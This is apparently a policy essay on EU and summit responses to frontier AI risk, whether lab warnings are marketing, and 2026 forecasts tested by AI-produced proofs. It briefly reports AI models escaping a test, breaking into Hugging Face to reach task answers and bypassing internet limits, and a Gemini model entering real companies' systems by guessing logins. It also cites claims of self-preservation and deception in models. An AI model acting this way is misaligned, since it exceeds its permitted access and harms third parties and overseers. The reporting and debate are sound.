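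The summit's European critics disagreed about how to recover from it. Torchio wanted Europe to enforce its own laws and stay in the summit series, which she thought was the best hope for international coordination. Ó hÉigeartaigh said it would be a mistake to bring extreme risks back into the next summit, because covering them along with diversity and social harms would produce weak results on everything and set the two communities against each other. He wanted separate talks on the most advanced models, which he thought the Americans could accept more easily. Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for its use in the public interest. They also pointed to the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments met to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power and ended up with a place to discuss nuclear safety during the Cold War.

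The separate meetings Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes might well achieve more, but they would also make it easy for a government to attend one and skip the other, which is a drawback for both camps.

### New Delhi, and then the United Nations

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* judged it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The final declaration still addressed safety, calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for the technology's benefits. Leading labs and Indian companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

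Nearly everyone signed this time. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) initially reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) later reported 89 countries and the EU, including every G7 member. The United States signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Since he could accept the declaration, it clearly required little of the United States. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismissed the result as another round of generic, voluntary promises. Safety advocates had made much the same complaint about Paris.

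Some European officials had wanted to stop holding these summits. After Paris they told CSIS that they might ask to concentrate instead on existing international work, including the United Nations' regular dialogue between governments on AI and its independent scientific panel. The Paris statement had reaffirmed support for both. In September 2026 the panel warned about loss of control, which France had kept off the summit's agenda.

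## How the European Commission came to back a slowdown

In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen warned about AI escaping control and offered to help the frontier labs slow down. European officials had never agreed on how seriously to take that danger. In 2023 von der Leyen herself had described AI as a possible threat to humanity, and in 2025 she had described it as something Europe urgently needed.

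### From extinction to independence

In June 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission under its president, Ursula von der Leyen, thought AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity. On 13 September, in her yearly State of the Union address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She also said that AI was advancing faster than even its developers had expected.

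Her proposals were much milder than the warning. She wanted a global panel of AI experts, like the UN's climate science panel, and offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers. She also praised American companies for agreeing to voluntary safety rules. Apart from the AI Act, which was already under negotiation, none of her proposals would have restrained AI labs.

In its AI Continent plan of April 2025, the Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and hoped to raise €20 billion for them. It justified them partly by saying that the next generation of models would bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

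This comes closest to the example that Shrishak and Birhane's argument lacked, a spending plan that officials defended by pointing to AGI. It doesn't prove that hype led to the spending, because the Commission also wanted to depend less on American and Chinese technology companies, as heise's *Resilience 2.0* explains. That would be a reason to build computing centres even if AGI never arrived.

The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the funding, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *State of the Union 2025* (2025). In her State of the Union address that September, von der Leyen called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence", as quoted in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026).

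The scientists who objected to von der Leyen's May 2025 forecast could have made a similar complaint about her 2023 speech. Both times she largely accepted what AI developers expected of their technology. Someone who believes very powerful AI is coming may fear it or want to own it, and critics of AGI forecasts dispute that belief.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Any European company that had built a product on them lost access for nearly three weeks, and no European authority had any say in the decision.

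On 7 July, six days after the models came back, the Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity. Euronews reported it under the headline *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). That dependence is especially awkward in cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders who have it before attackers do.

But the loss of access was, if anything, a reason for Europe to build its own frontier models quickly, so it doesn't explain why von der Leyen backed a slowdown in September.

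A series of incidents better explains the Commission's support for a slowdown. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. In July the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it paused tests of its Astra model over concerns about what it could do in a cyberattack, according to KP.UA's *Глава Єврокомісії закликала сповільнити розвиток ШІ через ризики для безпеки*.

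On 25 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she added, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). This was 18 days before Dario Amodei published his essay calling on labs to "pace the frontier", so the Commission's concern about control didn't come from him. But the remedies she mentioned were the AI Act, continuous monitoring and international cooperation, so the idea of slowing down seems to have come from the industry.

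### The speech of 16 September

The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its own summary of the speech, begins the part on AI with von der Leyen's remark that she is "an optimist" about the technology "if we get it right". It then lists three plans:

- The Commission will invite the leading labs to talks on what Europe could do to help "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier".
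- It will continue working with like-minded partners on evaluating models, verification and early warning.
- In November it will present initiatives for industrial AI in health, transport, food and farming, manufacturing, and defence and space.

This part of the summary doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

Von der Leyen was more alarming in the chamber, where she said that models now in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and would soon be in the hands of adversaries with a very different view of the world. She also thought that the dangers of self-improving models were becoming clearer, and that agents that escaped their environments or inserted malicious code were only the tip of the iceberg, according to B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026). By self-improving models she presumably meant AI that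 helps to build its own more capable successors, which could speed up progress until people can no longer check it.

In 2023 she had quoted a general statement about extinction. This time she could cite events from that summer, although her worst fears about self-improvement were still predictions.

She argued for slowing down because the heads of the most advanced companies "tell us that it is time to slow down ...", and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". But the developers disagreed, so their advice alone couldn't settle the question. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position the day before the speech, as Stanciuc points out.

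Von der Leyen then urged Europeans to seize the opportunities in AI. She said Europe didn't have to develop the frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it". The key, she said, was to create the value that AI had not yet delivered, by moving it off the screen and into factories, hospital wards, farms, energy grids, self-driving cars and defence. Her remark that AI had not yet delivered this value was consistent with criticism of AI hype.

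Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025. It is also hard to reconcile with what happened in June, because a hospital that relies on an American model benefits only while Washington allows access. The claim is strongest where an older or freely available model is good enough, which Jo Caudron argues is true of most work, and weakest for defence against hacking, the danger von der Leyen had just described.

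### Borrowed words

Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" with the part on AI. She told Soares and Jahangir that she had heard Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". Her complaint also applies to the policy, because the Commission describes Europe as only supporting an effort the industry is already making. That could leave the labs to decide how fast is too fast. Crider also thought Europe knew it needed its own infrastructure but acted as if it could advance only through the big technology companies.

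The signatories of the November 2025 open letter objected to von der Leyen's reliance on Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang. Ten months later she again relied on company heads, probably including two of the same men, but this time to justify restraint. Anyone who thought Amodei's word was poor evidence that human-level AI was close should be equally reluctant to accept it as proof that it is time to slow down.

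But in 2026 von der Leyen had other evidence. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the United Nations' expert panel considered loss of control a real possibility. Much of what the public knew about the incidents came from the labs, but outsiders can investigate a break-in at another organisation, which they can't do with a forecast. She could have based her case on the incidents and the panel without citing the chief executives.

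Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory instead found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails when the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". He was referring to the omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. His criticism is fair about present harms but less convincing about the dangers in the speech, because the omnibus did not delay the duties for the most capable models.

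Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was more pleased and called her "unusually direct" about the risks. But he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent testing of the most powerful models, and "a credible answer" to what to do if nobody could show that people were still in control of a system.

The Commission had an answer of that kind for social media. In the same speech, von der Leyen announced a law to protect children online, and the Commission promised to "reverse the burden of proof" by making platforms prove they were safe. It announced a discussion for the frontier labs instead. The difference may be justified, because there is no agreed way yet to prove that a frontier model is safe, but that is also a reason for the caution Uuk wants.

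Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, thought the invitation to the labs showed that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier risks. She agreed that Europe didn't have to win the race to build ever larger models, but warned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. This is a problem for both halves of von der Leyen's plan, because without people who understand the newest models, Europe would find it harder to keep its lead in industrial uses and to judge whether a lab had really slowed down.

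Sofie Carsten Nielsen, an international director at the employers' group Dansk Industri, supported von der Leyen's speech but said nothing about a slowdown. She was satisfied that von der Leyen was looking at innovation as well as regulation, and told B.T. that Europe needed investment, computing power and data to match the United States and China.

### What Brussels can slow down

When reporters asked about Amodei's proposal in the week of the speech, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If so, it isn't obvious what the labs would come to discuss. The Commission may have been distinguishing between safety, which the AI Act covers, and the pace of development, which the Act doesn't limit.

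Even on safety, the Act's coverage is uncertain. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But the Commission's strongest powers, which let it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, concern the EU market, and several of the incidents happened during testing. Two days after the speech, Google disclosed another incident, in which a Gemini model in a cybersecurity test had entered the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details that it treated as permitted by the test.

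Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around when a company puts something on sale. He thinks that using its powers on an unreleased model raises difficult questions of interpretation. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also sees a practical problem, because a company can say it has fixed the fault or has replaced the model with another. He would check whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the Code of Practice, and might require them to keep a model off the internet until they have solved its safety problems. That would be a modest slowdown that didn't depend on chief executives' goodwill.

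Brando Benifei thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but needs money, expertise and political backing to use them. The office also needs to hear about incidents, and the Commission has admitted that OpenAI didn't submit the report the Act required about the RubyGems incident in May.

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over von der Leyen's plan, and that sceptics noted most leading developers are outside Europe. The EU can't order a laboratory in California to stop training a model, but it can threaten to keep the model out of Europe, which should matter to a company that wants European customers. Carrying out the threat would leave those customers without access, as they were in June, but this time because of an EU decision.

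### After the speech

In October the incidents became the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Von der Leyen had not set a date for the meeting with the labs or named any guests, and in early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place.

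On 13 November the EU's national leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, up from the five planned in 2025. She also said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

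Europe can consistently support a slowdown at the leading labs while building more computing power of its own, because it is behind and a pause would give it time to catch up. This doesn't show that von der Leyen had that motive, and she had said that Europe didn't need to build frontier models. But the Commission had originally justified the gigafactories partly by the prospect of models approaching AGI. If Europe doesn't mean to train such models, the case for spending €30 billion has to rest on how hospitals, factories and start-ups would use the computing power.

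## Whether commercial interest explains the warnings

Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown partly because the heads of AI companies had called for one. Many critics would call that a poor reason to believe anything about AI. They argue that a company gains if people think its product could change the world or end it, so its statements saying so are marketing. The argument is attractive because people who accept it don't have to judge the danger for themselves, which is hard to do from outside the labs.

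As with the AGI forecasts, a speaker's commercial interest is a reason to give the warnings less weight, but it doesn't make them wrong. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026), a left-wing writer, sees an AI bubble and won't take the labs' claims at face value, yet he argues that current technology is on track for AGI "with all the associated risks".

### How far a warning should move a listener

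Suppose, as a made-up example, that a listener thinks one in ten new technologies is seriously dangerous. Out of 1,000 technologies, the listener would expect 100 to be dangerous and 900 not to be.

If warnings are free publicity, companies will issue them whether or not the danger is real. Suppose they warn about 90 of the dangerous technologies and 720 of the harmless ones. Then 90 of the 810 warnings, or about 11%, are correct. A listener who already put the chance of danger at 10% learns almost nothing from a warning.

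Now suppose that speakers lose money, a job or a lead over competitors when they give a warning. Fewer people will give one, and they will need a better reason. If they warn about 40 of the dangerous technologies and 45 of the harmless ones, 40 of the 85 warnings are correct, or about 47%, and the listener should be much more worried than before.

A warning that is easy to issue provides almost no evidence that a product is dangerous, but it doesn't push the probability of danger below the initial 10%. That would happen only if companies warned more often about harmless products than about dangerous ones. This could be the case, since a company with a disappointing product may have the most need for dramatic warnings. But a critic who treats a warning as a sign of safety has to show that companies behave this way, not just that they have a commercial interest in warning.

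The 45 false alarms also matter because people sometimes give up a great deal for a mistaken belief. A warning that involves such a sacrifice is therefore better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the danger is real. Ten warnings from colleagues who have all read the same research are also much weaker evidence than ten independent warnings.

### Evidence that danger sells

The promise of AGI brings in money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's stock market debut in November broke records. Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

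Neither of these promises mentions extinction, so treating the warnings as marketing takes a further argument. The writer Richard Seymour (2026) makes one in *The extinction pitch*. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term the American scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The article first appeared in the American socialist magazine Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to Jacobin's summary, insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work "demands unprecedented investment".

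Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers may say that it has a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, but people who tell stories of doom then treat the goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He says people who fear extinction keep building AI because they think worse people will build it if conscientious people don't, so "the risk is the justification". He also notes that talk of extinction hasn't hurt the valuations of companies like Anthropic.

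His strongest point is about justification, because it shows how a company can use a warning to argue for funding that company in particular. The point about valuations is weaker, since Anthropic's valuation could have risen because customers were paying for its models, regardless of what its staff said about extinction.

Seymour's own example, the break-in at Hugging Face, weakens the argument about goals. He says that nothing went rogue, because OpenAI had built a system for hacking and the models did as instructed. But by his account, the models worked out that a Hugging Face server held the answers to their tasks and found a way around the limits on their internet access. OpenAI had asked them to solve the tasks, not to break into another company. If models can do this without having goals, their lack of goals isn't very reassuring.

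Seymour also says he doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, believe what they say. If they are sincere, the companies' interest may explain why an employer tolerates or repeats their warnings, but not why they give them.

An AI company might tolerate warnings about the technology because they help with hiring. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so a reputation for taking danger seriously must be worth a lot of money. This is perhaps the best commercial explanation for the warnings,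 and it works even if everyone involved is honest.

The American technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, uses the phrase "doom marketing" for warnings that he thinks are meant to impress investors, partners, consumers and governments with the technology's power. He doesn't expect AI to exterminate anyone, and worries more about the companies that use it for surveillance and to replace workers. But he also thinks the fear of extinction may strengthen the movement against big technology companies, which would make the warnings risky advertising for them.

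People can distrust AI companies without believing that the companies' warnings are marketing. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which *Jacobin* published eight days before Seymour's piece, treats the risks as real and the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing them.

### Selling superintelligence, fighting the warning

In *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("Confusing warning with advertising"), Axel Fersen (2026) makes the fullest European case against the marketing explanation. He begins with a June 2023 commentary from the German site netzpolitik.org that called AI hype the best marketing technology companies could wish for. He thinks much of the German public still sees superintelligence as a Silicon Valley sales pitch.

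Fersen replies that companies sell superintelligence as a product but fight the warning about it. If the warning raised share prices, he argues, the industry would promote it as hard as it could. Instead, in August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates from both American parties.

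Fersen also looks at who makes the marketing argument in the United States. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that concern about AI risk had become a "cult" and that many of the people warning about it were "paid to be doomers". In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering as part of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture. Anthropic had supported a California law requiring AI companies to be more open about their safety practices. Fersen concludes that Germans who dismiss the warnings as corporate advertising are unintentionally using the same language as people who want to speed up AI development.

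Sharing this argument with Andreessen is uncomfortable for European critics, most of whom want stricter rules, but it doesn't refute them. He has an interest in calling the warnings marketing, and he may still be right. Rejecting the argument because of who makes it would be the same mistake as rejecting a warning because of who gives it.

Fersen's evidence about money is also incomplete, because a company can oppose rules without opposing warnings. It might benefit from a reputation for dangerous power while paying to keep regulators away. AlgorithmWatch accuses the industry of roughly this. Brockman's company fits the accusation quite well, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement.

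Fersen's argument is stronger for people who sell AI but reject the warnings. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, profits from almost every new data centre, so if fear of superintelligence brought in investment, Huang should be one of the people spreading it most. Instead he told a conference in September 2026, "We don't need any new laws."

Comparing the promises with the warnings makes the difference clearer. Even in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

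| | What they promise | What they say or do about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Cures for most major diseases | Warns of catastrophe and asks for binding rules |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "The AGI era" | Altman signed the extinction statement and supported Amodei; Brockman co-founded Leading the Future |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Opposed Amodei's slowdown |
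| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Says AGI has arrived | Wants no new laws |

The AI companies all make promises, as one would expect if promises are good for business. They disagree about the danger, which suggests that warnings can hurt a business as well as help it. Warnings may attract investors and customers, as promises do, but they can also frighten customers, upset staff and give politicians a reason to step in. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator was in place. Congress may never pass it, but few companies would want their marketing to lead to such a bill.

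Donald Trump has shown that a politician can accept the promise of AI while rejecting the warnings about it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that on 10 September he told reporters he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about losing the AI race to China. *Enter the hoax buster* (Euronews, 2026) reports that within days he had called the fears a "hoax". A week later he told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. Trump evidently finds utopian hype much more useful than panic, although Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, thinks, perhaps rightly, that both rest on the same misleading metaphors.

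### People with less to sell

Warnings from people who don't sell AI are the hardest to explain by commercial interest. Geoffrey Hinton said of future digital beings in his 2024 Nobel banquet speech, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." Constantin reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 because he thought leading models already showed signs of self-preservation and deception. Marketing also doesn't easily explain the call both men signed that October to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it.

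Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio aren't entirely disinterested. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, needs donors, and both men helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, so they may find it flattering to think their work is powerful enough to end the world. Their warnings are hard to explain as salesmanship, but the warnings could still be wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disagrees with them.

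Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, before he resigned in early September 2026. He gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The shares would have become his two months later, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts.

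Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he's right, this is strong evidence against the marketing explanation, because people exaggerating a danger to sell a product should sound more alarmed in public than in private.

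Coxon is only one witness, and outsiders can't check what his colleagues told him. But some of those colleagues backed him publicly. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That reply can't have helped Anthropic, since it presents itself as the careful company.

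This evidence makes it quite hard to maintain that the fear inside the labs is an act, but it doesn't show that Coxon and Hubinger are right about the danger. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

### What the warning has cost Anthropic

Amodei is a harder case because he still runs a company that sells the product. In his first essay on pacing the frontier, from 12 September 2026, he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

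He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He acknowledged that his company's warnings had drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

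Because of that phrase, Amodei gives up little by making the warning, as in the example above. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. But a sincere person in a race would ask for the same thing, since slowing down alone might hand the lead to someone less careful. Amodei would be about equally likely to write the essay whether he was sincere or advertising, so reading it will mostly leave people's opinion of him unchanged.

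In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing and argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit the company. He says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

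Karpf's best objection is to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators in the labs, and argues that if they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before that company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

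Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly answers this objection. In it, he asks Congress for a law that would cover evaluators, risk assessments, audits, the pace of frontier development and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also acted on its own. It postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

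Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This weakens Karpf's claim that Amodei wants only rules Anthropic already follows, but it also means that Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as its chief executive recommends.

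The delay may not have cost much either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day. The rise could have many causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. If investors reward caution, it is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if they punished it.

In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that companies that obey a new AI law should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness, and that American states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would ask for the opposite. Others have been slow to join him, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

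### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Conduct is better evidence of sincerity than essays are, provided that an advertiser would be unlikely to behave the same way. A sincere speaker should be more willing to:

- accept costs that competitors don't share;
- support rules that could hurt their own company, with an enforcer it neither chooses nor pays;
- publish evidence that outsiders can check, including evidence of the company's own failures;
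- tell investors and customers the same thing as lawmakers;
- keep a promise after it becomes expensive.

By these standards, Coxon does very well and Zuckerberg's promise of superintelligence is uninformative. The labs fall in between. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that failed its safety standards, which a company interested only in marketing would be unlikely to do, but its president helps fund candidates who favour the industry. Anthropic has accepted a delay and supports full liability, but its evaluators work there because it invited them. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

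Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. If a competitor releases a much better model before then, waiting will hurt Anthropic's business far more than it did in November, and the company's decision will be better evidence of its sincerity than either of Amodei's essays.

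## How the forecasts and the doubts have fared

Forecasters and sceptics can both be sincere and still be wrong. By early December 2026, only some of what each side had said in 2024 and 2025 could be checked, because few of them had said what would prove them wrong.

### What each side committed itself to

Ursula von der Leyen forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 but gave no test for judging whether it had. Dario Amodei described the capability he expected in more detail but was less definite about the date. In 2024 he wrote that extremely capable AI could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* treated this as an admission that he had no clear timeline. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated that it could be one or two years away or considerably further out. He had in mind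 AI equivalent to perhaps 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen said that no proper evidence supported her forecast. That claim was about 2025, so later events can't change whether it was true. They also called the forecast inaccurate, which was a prediction about 2026.

The doubts backed by the most people came from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). According to a forum post by Teun van der Weij, the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Of all respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 60% expected human-like thinking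 to need methods that were at least half symbolic. Symbolic methods follow explicit logical rules instead of patterns learned from data.

The 76% figure comes from a question about whether scaling alone would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone could expect AGI within five years and still think that scaling alone won't produce it.

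| Statement | Made in | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later | 2024 | Nothing yet, because he gave no odds and no latest date |
| AAAI respondents: scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI | March 2025 | AGI that developers reached mainly by scaling |
| Von der Leyen: AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | May 2025 | Very little, because she set no test |
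| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Autumn 2025 | No such system by then, though OpenAI does the measuring |
| The letter's signatories: the forecast for 2026 is inaccurate | November 2025 | AI that reasons nearly as well as people by the end of 2026 |

### A year of proofs

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Futurism quotes OpenAI's claim that AI had for the first time "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". In September the company released its proof on the Millennium Problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This problem led to the accusations of plagiarism.

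On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counted 372, though others give different totals. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

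Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. With *n* yes-or-no variables, trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Better methods had cut the exponent to a fraction of *n*, but under the hypothesis no method could get below some fixed fraction. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so in this case people could follow the argument quite quickly.

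Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and this governs how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He didn't publish an ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

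A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, not an easier statement. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Some of those programs have been proven unable to accept a false argument.

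Almost nobody had expected this so soon. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned that AI could end in catastrophe, gives some examples in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). A few days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. In 2024, Gary Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve it.

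The critics wanted von der Leyen to consult impartial scientists instead of chief executives. That is sensible where money is at stake, but on this question the people with nothing to sell were wrong by nine years or more. Impartial forecasters can be much too cautious, just as those with a financial interest can be much too bold, though this is only one question and people tend to write about the forecasts that failed.

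### What the proofs say about general intelligence

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus accepts the result and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing", but denies that it means AGI has arrived. One of his reasons is that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and an AGI would not have needed that guidance.

This criticism is right about the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't cover the rest of the year's results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison in which *Quanta Magazine* found that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and reported that a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

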